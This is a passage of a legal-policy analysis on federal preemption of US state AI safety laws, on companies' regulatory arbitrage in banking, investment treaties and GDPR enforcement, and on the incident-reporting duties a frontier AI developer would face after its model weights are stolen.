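Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed that division between development and use in a discussion draft released in June 2026. In exchange for preemption, their draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay for outside audits under federal supervision.

Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as setting its training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it meets the thresholds for release. Deployment means making a model available for use, copying or combination with other software. Three kinds of state law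 would survive: laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on activities at or after deployment, including the sale and use of products built on the model.

Under Bullock's functional reading, the section would displace any state law that mainly works to regulate development, or that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay replying to him, defends a narrow reading and objects that he repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI *model* development". The draft defines a model as a set of "parameter values or weights", so a company that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model does not develop a model. Only a few companies train frontier models, while very many build products on them.

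The difference matters most for state laws that govern products but may affect training.

On either reading, California would lose the power to require a safety framework under SB 53, because the framework sets out how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it. The draft's effect on the duty to report incidents is less certain. If a released model helps someone attack a power station, the incident happens after deployment, and section 121 preserves laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment". California could argue that this duty survives even on Bullock's reading. The sponsors evidently intend otherwise, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize". But Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish federalising a law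 from preempting it, so a court would have only the words of section 121 to apply.

SB 53 also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. If staff use counts as making a model "available for use", the model is already deployed, so California could keep regulating that use. Otherwise, the rule concerns development, and federal law would displace it. The Council of Europe's AI convention has nearly the same ambiguity in its exclusion for research.

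California's **AB 2013** requires companies to post summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. The sponsors list it as preempted, Bullock considers this almost certain, and the narrow-reading essay accepts that the parts on training data arguably regulate model development. California could still argue that AB 2013 does not tell anyone which data to use, that the duty to post a summary arises when a company makes its system available to the public, and that a company can comply by keeping records and publishing them. This argument would probably fail because the records describe only training, but it is stronger than the general agreement suggests.

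Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, forbids developing an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office expects general laws on such material to survive preemption, but TRAIGA doesn't easily fit the exception for generally applicable laws because it singles out AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in these bills, but the term at least excludes laws aimed specifically at AI.

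Bullock therefore expects section 121 to displace the Texas bans on development. On the narrow reading, the bans survive because they concern systems rather than models. The essay adds that Texas may not seek a civil penalty "for an artificial intelligence system that has not been deployed". It concludes that Texas can't enforce the law against model development, which is slightly overstated because Texas could still penalize a company for its purpose in developing a system once that system is deployed.

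Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to produce abusive images, then sells access to it. Fine-tuning is development under section 121, and a ban on fine-tuning a model for that purpose looks like specific regulation of development, so Texas might not be able to enforce one. It could still prosecute the sale under any law that covers distribution, and it could still use its general criminal law. Texas would lose little in practice in this case, though it would have to wait until the company released the model.

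**Idaho's chatbot law.** Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to tell users they are talking to AI, respond properly to suicidal users and protect minors. Bullock thinks section 121 might displace such laws if companies can realistically comply only by retraining their models. The essay answers that an operator can instead use filters, account settings, instructions to the model and human review. Idaho's Act also shields model developers from liability when another company's chatbot violates it. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper also expects chatbot laws to survive.

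The essay has the better argument on Idaho, and the law should survive on both readings. A stricter law would be harder to defend. If a state required that a model never discuss suicide methods with a child, and filters kept missing those conversations, the operator might have to retrain the model. On the functional reading, the law's validity would then depend on how well filters work, and could change as the technology changes.

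The narrow reading fits the text better. The word "model" appears throughout section 121, and its exception for products built on models would mean little if the section displaced every law that affected training. But the sponsors' own list gives Bullock some support. It includes part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video that their services generate. That law regulates what a service does after release, so if the sponsors think section 121 covers it, the section may be less narrow than the essay suggests. A court need not follow the sponsors' view, but a developer would cite it.

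Bullock writes that an amendment limiting the clause to the state frontier-safety laws would win over most of the AI safety community. It would also avoid several years of litigation over a clause that is supposed to last three years.

### What states would keep, and when

State attorneys general would keep a role under the draft. They could opt in to receive developers' incident and audit reports, and could sue for penalties when a developer breached the federal duties. Trahan's office calls this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", but the states' role is weaker than that suggests because the federal Attorney General can take over. Under the audit provisions, a federal suit blocks new state suits over the same violations and pauses existing ones. A state can resume its case only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal government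 settled for little money, the state would probably have to accept the result.

The protection for common-law remedies also has the kind of weakness exposed in *Geier*. Section 121 provides that nothing "in this section" alters such remedies, but that wording does not cover the rest of the Act or the regulations under it. A developer sued for releasing a dangerous model could argue that the federal rules were meant to leave the choice of safeguards to developers and their auditors, and that a jury should not second-guess it. The plaintiff could reply, following *Williamson*, that the rules set a minimum and were not meant to protect the choice itself. The draft openly overrides state liability for one group, licensed auditors, who would be immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

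Timing is a clearer problem. If Congress enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, section 121 would displace state laws from that day until 1 January 2030. Developers would not need to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, and that duty would also expire in 2030. Illinois could not require its own audits in the first year, because a state audit of how developers test their models would regulate development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this gap, noting that the draft relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, while preemption could take effect without any preparation.

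### Proposals since June

The FRONTIER Act, a further text that Trahan's office published in July, would make the start of audits even less certain. The very largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the government licensing the first one with capacity to take the work, so the duty would never begin if the government never licensed one.

Unlike section 121, the bill in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines its effect on state law by a list of subjects, starting with what developers disclose about their policies and frameworks for frontier risk. Such a list is easier to apply than a line between development and deployment. For example, SB 53's framework duty falls within a listed subject whether it concerns a model before or after release.

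The FRONTIER Act also sets an order of precedence between federal powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground unless another statute expressly referred to the section. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. No rule settled how that order related to other AI law. The bill would make such an order unenforceable if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, might still avoid the rule. The clause binds only the federal government, not state officials.

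The Senate draft from talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would pair a duty of care with an override of state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. When Stan described the talks in mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. If the final text displaced state negligence law and did not let victims sue under the duty of care, they might have no claim at all.

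### One national rulebook or state floors?

A frontier developer can't train separate models for California and Texas at reasonable cost. It trains one model and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, even though people in other states can't vote in its elections. This is the best argument for a single national rule on development, and it doesn't depend on opposing regulation. The argument is much weaker for rules on use, because a company can easily show a different notice or age check in each state.

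Federal regulators could also do the work better than states. Bullock, who opposes the draft as written, makes this case more fully than most of its supporters. Addressing serious AI risks may require classified information, technical staff and detailed regulations, which the federal government can provide and Illinois or California mostly can't. Under Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects the auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and remove bad ones. He also points to X.AI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework. Federal regulations could set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

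*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the states have already done much of the experimenting. The more demanding bills failed, and the ones that passed are modest and resemble what leading companies already do. Congress could therefore adopt what worked. But the same finding weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. If the state laws on frontier models are this similar, a company that complies with one already does most of what the others require.

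Supporters of state floors mainly point out that states passed three frontier-safety laws while Congress passed none. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected in a statement reported by Roll Call that the June draft would replace today's floor with a federal ceiling. The draft may do the most harm by blocking laws that states have not yet written. Bullock expects AI risks to grow, and thinks the draft would stop states from responding in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with measures that were politically impossible in 2026. The three-year limit on the ban helps only if Congress lets the ban expire, and Congress could instead extend it without improving the federal rules.

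A floor also protects against a federal agency that does little. Bullock notes that the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would run the new system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. With state laws still in force, a weak federal regulator would do the public much less harm. In a letter to the Senate published by Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, a coalition therefore asks Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it".

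Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which state rules are stronger than the federal ones. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is plainly stronger than the fifteen days in the June draft. An Illinois audit, by an auditor the developer picks under loose criteria, is harder to compare with a later federal audit by a licensed auditor.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of such a floor. The Act does set a floor for factories and power stations, which states may regulate more strictly than the federal government does, but it mostly sets a ceiling for new cars. Only California may seek a federal waiver for stricter emission standards, and other states may then copy California's rules but not write their own. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of standards.

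The car model suits frontier AI better than the factory model because developers, like car manufacturers, make one product for a national market. It would let one state go further than Congress without subjecting developers to fifty versions of the same duty. But that state would need a waiver, which the federal government could refuse or revoke, and Congress and the president revoked several of California's in 2025. There is much less reason to limit states this way when they regulate how schools, employers and chatbot operators use AI.

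## How have companies chosen among overlapping regimes?

Companies rarely explain why they chose a particular forum, so critics tend to infer the motive from the result. Governments sometimes choose openly, as Ireland did when it took Britain to arbitration over the Sellafield plant.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose an AI company moves its European head office from Milan to Dublin, and a milder regulator then takes over its case. The company may have wanted to escape the Italian regulator or to pay lower taxes. Either motive would lead to the same change of regulator, so the change alone can't prove regulatory arbitrage.

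Proving arbitrage requires evidence that the company moved or restructured, that it gained a lighter or more favourable regime by doing so, and that this was its reason. An internal document or a tribunal's finding is good evidence of the reason. Timing is weaker evidence, because large companies restructure often and some regulator is usually investigating them. A case is proven if the evidence is good on all three points, and probable if the evidence of the reason is only timing or what outsiders thought. It is unproven if the only evidence of the reason is that the company benefited. If the company did not gain a lighter or more favourable regime, there was no arbitrage.

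This test will miss some real cases, since a well-advised company doesn't write down that it is looking for a weaker regulator.

### Countrywide changes its supervisor

A US bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, largely determines which federal agency supervises it. In 2006 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, owned a national bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised both savings banks, known as thrifts, and their parent companies. Countrywide applied to turn its bank into a thrift. The OTS approved, and the bank was to start operating as one on 12 March 2007, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

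Countrywide said it wanted to convert for efficiency and the convenience of a single primary regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. But the headline of Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift* cited a "friendlier" OTS and less oversight. HousingWire's *Countrywide's Move to Thrift Underscores Expected Impact of Industry Regulation* relays a report from the time that the OTS also had less stringent capital reserve requirements.

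The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found better evidence of the motive. Its 2011 report cites an internal Countrywide paper that described the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in supervising parent companies. That proves the case, although Countrywide may also have wanted the convenience of a single regulator.

How much Countrywide gained is less clear. Investors greeted the plan with "a big yawn", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Wall Street Sees Little Impact from Countrywide's Charter Change*. The switch can also explain only so much of Countrywide's collapse, because the company had already made most of the loans that ruined it by the time the mortgage market seized up in the summer of 2007.

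The possibility of switching may have mattered more than this one switch. Both the OCC and the OTS depended on fees from the banks they supervised. *Neglect and Inaction*, a paper by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns for borrowers, argues that the two agencies came to see banks as customers and were reluctant to do anything that might lead one to switch charters. If so, a bank could benefit from being able to switch without ever doing so. The Inquiry Commission's majority reached a similar conclusion and wrote of "a race to the weakest supervisor".

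### Federal preemption of state lending laws

A federal charter also protected banks from state law. Georgia and several other states had passed laws against predatory lending, such as loans with fees that the borrower could not hope to repay. In January 2004 the OCC declared that national banks did not have to follow state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their mortgage lending. Thrifts had had an even wider exemption since 1996. Countrywide's bank already had most of this protection before it switched, so its move was mainly a choice of supervisor.

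Other companies did gain the exemption by restructuring. Wachovia Mortgage became a subsidiary of a national bank in January 2003 and gave up its Michigan registration a few months later. Michigan's regulator objected, but the Supreme Court held in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007) that the state could not supervise the subsidiary. In the year after the OCC's rule, JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and the Bank of Montreal moved banks with roughly $1 trillion in assets from state to national charters, according to the Inquiry Commission. The lighter rules probably motivated these moves, but a bank that operates in many states has other reasons to want one national charter.

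Researchers and regulators disagree about how much preemption contributed to the crisis. Di Maggio and Kermani (2017), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties where national banks had large and small market shares, in states with and without predatory-lending laws. In states with such laws, the OCC's preemption rule raised annual lending by roughly a tenth in counties where national banks had the largest shares, relative to those where they had the smallest. House prices and employment in the high-share counties rose faster until 2006 and then fell more sharply. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) found that exempting national banks from these laws made certain kinds of their loans more likely to default.

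The OCC replied that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only about a tenth of subprime loans in 2006. Much of the rest came from mortgage companies that the states could regulate. Preemption probably made lending riskier where national banks were large, but it can't explain most of the subprime boom.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, put federal thrifts under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and narrowed federal preemption. A state consumer finance law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, if it prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers, or if another federal statute preempts it. The same standard applies to thrifts. Subsidiaries such as Wachovia Mortgage lost their exemption from state law, and the new federal consumer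 rules set minimum protections that states may exceed.

The Act also generally stops a bank from changing its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, unless the new supervisor has a plan for dealing with the problem and the old one doesn't object. This rule is well aimed because it blocks only the switch that looks most like an attempt to escape enforcement, and leaves banks free to change charter for ordinary reasons.

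The preemption standard has been harder to apply, since "significantly interferes" is vague. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to compare each state law with the laws it had considered in earlier cases. A bank may therefore have to litigate to learn whether a state law binds it.

### Philip Morris moves its Australian company to Hong Kong

An investment treaty typically lets a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before arbitrators instead of the country's own courts. Australia's 1993 investment treaty with Hong Kong gives investors this right, but its free trade agreement with the United States does not. On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. On 23 February 2011 the Hong Kong company of Philip Morris, an American group, acquired the shares in the group's Australian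 company, according to Dorsey's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd (HK) v Commonwealth of Australia* (2016), a law firm's note. The Hong Kong company served its notice of arbitration on 21 November, the day Parliament passed the packaging law, according to Williams's *Philip Morris v Australia award released* (2016).

Philip Morris argued that it was reorganising the whole group to "refine, rationalize and streamline" its structure, and that the Hong Kong company had controlled the Australian business since 2001 anyway. Australia disputed this control and called the claim an abuse of rights, according to IISD, a think tank that follows investment disputes.

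The tribunal dismissed the claim in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015). Under its test, a company abuses its rights if it restructures to gain treaty protection when it can already reasonably foresee the dispute. It found that treaty protection was the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the restructuring. No other company's motive here is better established, because the tribunal heard evidence and ruled on it.

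Conventus Law (2016) suggests that, under this test, Philip Morris might have kept its claim if it had restructured very early in the investment's life, before any dispute was in prospect. A company that expects regulation in general, but not a specific measure, can therefore arrange its treaty protection in advance.

Philip Morris lost its challenge to Australia's plain-packaging law, but the arbitrators took four years to dismiss the claim. In 2013 New Zealand's government announced that its plain-packaging law would wait until the legal challenges to Australia's were resolved. A company can delay regulation by choosing a forum even if its claim there is eventually dismissed.

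### Denial-of-benefits clauses

Many investment treaties have a denial-of-benefits clause, which typically lets a state refuse protection to a company that is owned or controlled by outsiders and has no substantial business in the country where it is registered. The state doesn't have to prove why the company registered there.

El Salvador successfully used such a clause against Pac Rim Cayman, the subsidiary of a Canadian mining company. The subsidiary moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in December 2007 and later brought a claim over a gold mine under a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries. In 2012 the tribunal rejected El Salvador's argument that the move was an abuse, but it upheld the denial of benefits because the subsidiary had no substantial business in the United States. The case continued under El Salvador's own investment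 law.

A denial-of-benefits clause might not have stopped Philip Morris's claim. If the group's Hong Kong company had staff there and ran a regional business, it would have fallen outside the clause, however recently it had acquired the Australian shares. The clause covers shell companies, but tribunals can also use the rule against abuse of rights to reject a claim by a real company if its restructuring was timed to gain treaty protection. Tribunals disagree about whether a state can invoke the clause after the investor has brought its claim. The *Pac Rim* tribunal allowed it, but the tribunal in *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), applying the Energy Charter Treaty, held that a denial has only future effect.

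### How the GDPR chooses a lead authority

Every EU country has a data protection authority, so a company with users in all twenty-seven countries could face a separate investigation of the same practice in each. The GDPR avoids this by giving one authority the lead. The company can influence which authority leads by choosing where to run its European business.

Suppose a chatbot company has its European head office in Dublin, and a user in Milan complains that it trained a model on her messages. The Italian authority first checks whether the processing is cross-border, which it is if the company has offices handling the data in several EU states, or if its only EU office handles data in a way that substantially affects people in several states. The authority then identifies the company's main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides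 why and how the company uses the data. The data protection authority in that country becomes the lead authority, so the case goes to Dublin.

The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects a reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. The Irish authority then issues the final decision.

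Italy's authority can keep a case that concerns only an Italian office or substantially affects only people in Italy. It can also take provisional measures in an emergency and act if the lead authority declines the case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate it.

A company needs more than a Dublin address to have its case handled in Ireland. In January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million for giving users unclear information and personalising advertisements without valid consent. Google argued that the case belonged in Ireland, where it had its European headquarters. The CNIL answered that the Irish office did not yet decide how Google used the data in question, so Google had no main establishment for this processing and France could act. France's highest administrative court upheld the decision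 in 2020.

Google's Irish company took charge of European users' data the day after the fine, a change Google had announced before the fine. Google said openly that it wanted to use the lead-authority system, which would let it deal with one regulator instead of many. That is arbitrage only if the one regulator is also more lenient.

France has kept some power over Google, and in September 2025 it fined the company €325 million over cookies and over advertisements inserted between users' e-mails. EDPB's *French SA* lists this as a national case because France relied on its own cookie and electronic-marketing rules. Those rules implement a separate EU directive, which the lead-authority system does not cover.

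### Is Ireland a lighter regime?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead privacy regulator for most of the largest American technology companies. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it also oversees how those based in Ireland train generative AI models on personal data. The Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and about €29 million in funding for the year.

Critics object that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is slow and too close to the companies. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports the privacy group noyb's complaint that companies have paid only 0.6% of the commission's fines. Noyb also objects to the 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta executive, as one of the three commissioners. Other authorities have had to push the commission to be stricter. In the 2021 WhatsApp case, it proposed a fine of at most €50 million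 but imposed €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened.

Ireland can cite its total fines in reply, but they are weak evidence of strictness because the companies that can owe the largest fines are in Ireland. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion since 2018, nearly four times as much as France, and eight of the ten largest GDPR fines. In September 2026 it fined Google another €403 million for mishandling location data, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026).

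The low collection rate is also weak evidence that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is lenient. Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. The Commission's *Fines*, updated in April 2026, lists about €20 million as collected, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Nearly all the other large fines were awaiting appeal. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the Commission had collected €125,000 of the €530 million it imposed in 2025. Companies cause this delay by appealing, which the Commission can't prevent, but a company deciding where to settle would still value the delay.

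The better complaint is that enforcement is slow. The Google inquiry took six years and covered conduct that ended in February 2020, so Google could say that the fine concerned "historical policies". Appeals may add several more years.

Even if Ireland is the lighter regime, that does not prove that companies originally moved there for its regulator. Google and Facebook chose Dublin in the 2000s, long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and PPC Land itself attributes the choice to corporate tax.

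Facebook moved many users' contracts out of Ireland shortly before the GDPR took effect. In April 2018 it confirmed to Reuters that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would contract with the American company instead of the Irish one. Those users could then no longer rely on the GDPR against an Irish company. Facebook said that it offered everyone the same privacy protections and that EU law required specific wording in its notices. The timing and that explanation strongly suggest that Facebook was choosing which legal regime would apply.

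The EU has tried to speed up the lead authorities. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that differences between national procedures had delayed cross-border cases. Regulation 2025/2518 will harmonise parts of those procedures from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025). Lead authorities will generally have fifteen months, plus up to twelve more for complex cases, and those using a simplified procedure will have twelve months, according to Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement*, which describes the 2025 political deal. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* adds that authorities will share an electronic case file, which should help them object to a weak draft. If the authorities keep to these deadlines, a company will gain less time by choosing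 a slow authority. The deadlines don't cover later court appeals.

### OpenAI gains a lead authority

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an office in the EU, so any national authority could investigate it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, and on 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban in April, on conditions.

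The Garante opened penalty proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which made the Irish authority the lead. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished, such as the failure to report the March fault. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced in December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. No other European authority has reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

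On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its first main establishment in the EU during an investigation, the authority in that country takes over the case unless another authority has already issued its final decision. The Garante argued that this covered only continuing breaches. The judge replied that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which leaves room for others, and that under the Garante's reading an authority would have to examine the merits of a case before it knew whether it had jurisdiction. Other authorities with open files on OpenAI had already sent them to Ireland.

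The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that Ireland will now take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can, at least for breaches that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, Italy has lost the power to punish those breaches without any other authority gaining it.

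Their worry is reasonable, but the gap may not exist. The opinion is meant to reduce the risk that no authority regards itself as the lead, so it is most naturally read as giving Ireland the whole case. The Irish inquiry into Google also reached back to 2018, before Google put its Irish company in charge of the data. Unlike OpenAI, though, Google already had an office in Dublin at that stage. An Irish fine for OpenAI's conduct in early 2023 would prompt an appeal on this point, which the EU's Court of Justice could settle. As of June 2026, the Garante could also still appeal to Italy's highest court.

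Whether OpenAI engaged in regulatory arbitrage is unproven. It escaped a fine because it had set up in Ireland, but the judgment contains no finding about its motive for doing so. OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's first order, and a company with millions of European users needs a European office anyway.

Future companies will know that they can move pending GDPR cases by opening an establishment in an EU country. ADVANT Nctm already calls the choice of country, and how quickly a company can get recognition there, a "strategic lever" for AI providers. Christakis and Monga point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up a month before the first fine, it could have every pending case moved to the country of its choice. The GDPR has no equivalent of the American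 rule that stops a bank from changing its charter during an enforcement case.

### Products that developers kept out of the EU

Developers have released several AI products late in the EU, or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish authority complained it had received too little information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most countries in December 2024 and the EU at the end of February 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models there, which process images as well as text, and blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment.

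A company that keeps a product out of the EU gives up its customers there instead of serving them under lighter rules, so these cases are not arbitrage. They are also poor evidence about the AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Meta's complaint was mainly about the use of Europeans' data for training, which the GDPR governs.

Meta's licence came closer to arbitrage. For the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, it gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. Meta's models could therefore still reach Europeans through an app made by a company in Texas, although a company in Berlin was not allowed to build the same app. It is doubtful that this restriction reduced Meta's legal duties, and if it did not, the case fails the test for arbitrage.

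A developer can also be slow to show its model to European officials. *OpenAI offre GPT 5.6 a Ue* (Pulcini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to GPT-5.6 for testing, while the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Such access may matter for Europe's defences, but it is different from releasing a model on the market.

### Refusing the code of practice

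In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". X.AI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

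Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't remove any of its duties under the Act. The company must still comply and show that it does by some other means, which may bring more questions from the Commission. If Kaplan is right that parts of the code go beyond the Act, Meta avoids only those parts, which the law never required.

### Threats to leave, and what leaving could gain

Developers have also threatened to move. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned the sponsor of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill on frontier models, in a letter that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. California's governor vetoed the bill the next month. His main stated reason was that it singled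 out the largest models regardless of how they were used. There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its head office because of a state AI law.

A company's threat to relocate can influence regulators even if it never moves, much as banks' freedom to change charter may have made their supervisors more lenient. But these threats were not very credible, because AI laws mostly apply based on where a product is offered, not where its developer is based. A Californian developer that moved to London or Singapore would owe the same duties under the EU AI Act for the same release. Choosing a friendly country inside the EU would not help either, since the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The choice of country could still determine which data protection authority oversees the company, as it did for OpenAI.

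American state laws work in a similar way. SB 53, for example, does not exempt developers headquartered outside California. A developer would have to stop serving the state to avoid the law, and few could afford to lose that revenue.

Moving out of California could help a company avoid duties that depend on what happens inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but a researcher who works in Texas might not be able to rely on a Californian employment rule. California would also have a much weaker claim to regulate internal use of a model under SB 53 if a company trained the model in Texas and let only its staff there use it. A developer that kept its strongest models for its own research might find such a move worthwhile.

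## What must a developer report after one serious incident?

In this hypothetical case, a Californian developer finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its best model and a log of conversations with 40,000 European users. The intruders got in with an engineer's stolen password. Nobody has been hurt. The company sells access to the model in Europe and the United States, has its main EU office in Dublin, and has signed the EU's code of practice. It used more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model and earns more than $500 million a year, so California, New York and Illinois class it as a large frontier developer.

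What a developer must report depends partly on the date. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it also starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Carahsoft, a supplier to US government agencies, lists incident reporting among the duties that begin that day.

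| Law | Who must hear | Deadline | Does this theft start the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning by Tuesday 9:00, fuller notice by Thursday 9:00, final report a month later | Yes, if the developer is a cloud provider |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | Thursday 9:00 | Yes, unless a risk to users is unlikely |
| GDPR | Affected users | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
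| AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay | Arguable |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | Saturday 16 January | Probably |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | No |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| All three states | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |

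### The European reports

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, sets the shortest deadline. It covers cloud computing providers, and a company that lets customers use its hosted model over the internet is probably one, though the definition doesn't mention AI. Under a 2024 Commission regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if it can lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets, and unpublished weights are almost certainly trade secrets. NIS2 binds companies through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing theirs, so the developer has to check the law of the country where it has its main EU office.

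Makers of digital products have had similar deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026. That Act would matter if the intruders had exploited a flaw in an app the developer sells, but it probably doesn't apply to a stolen password.

Under the GDPR, the developer reports to the Irish authority, which leads for the whole EU. A company with no EU establishment would have to notify the authority in every member state where affected users live. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, so the risk to users is probably high, in which case the developer must notify them too.

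The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In this theft, the model was the target and did nothing itself. The AI Office could argue that the theft harmed property or that the weak security breached users' rights, but the developer could reply that no AI system malfunctioned.

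Signatories to the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the chapter expressly includes the copying of model weights by an outsider. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. They also promise to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

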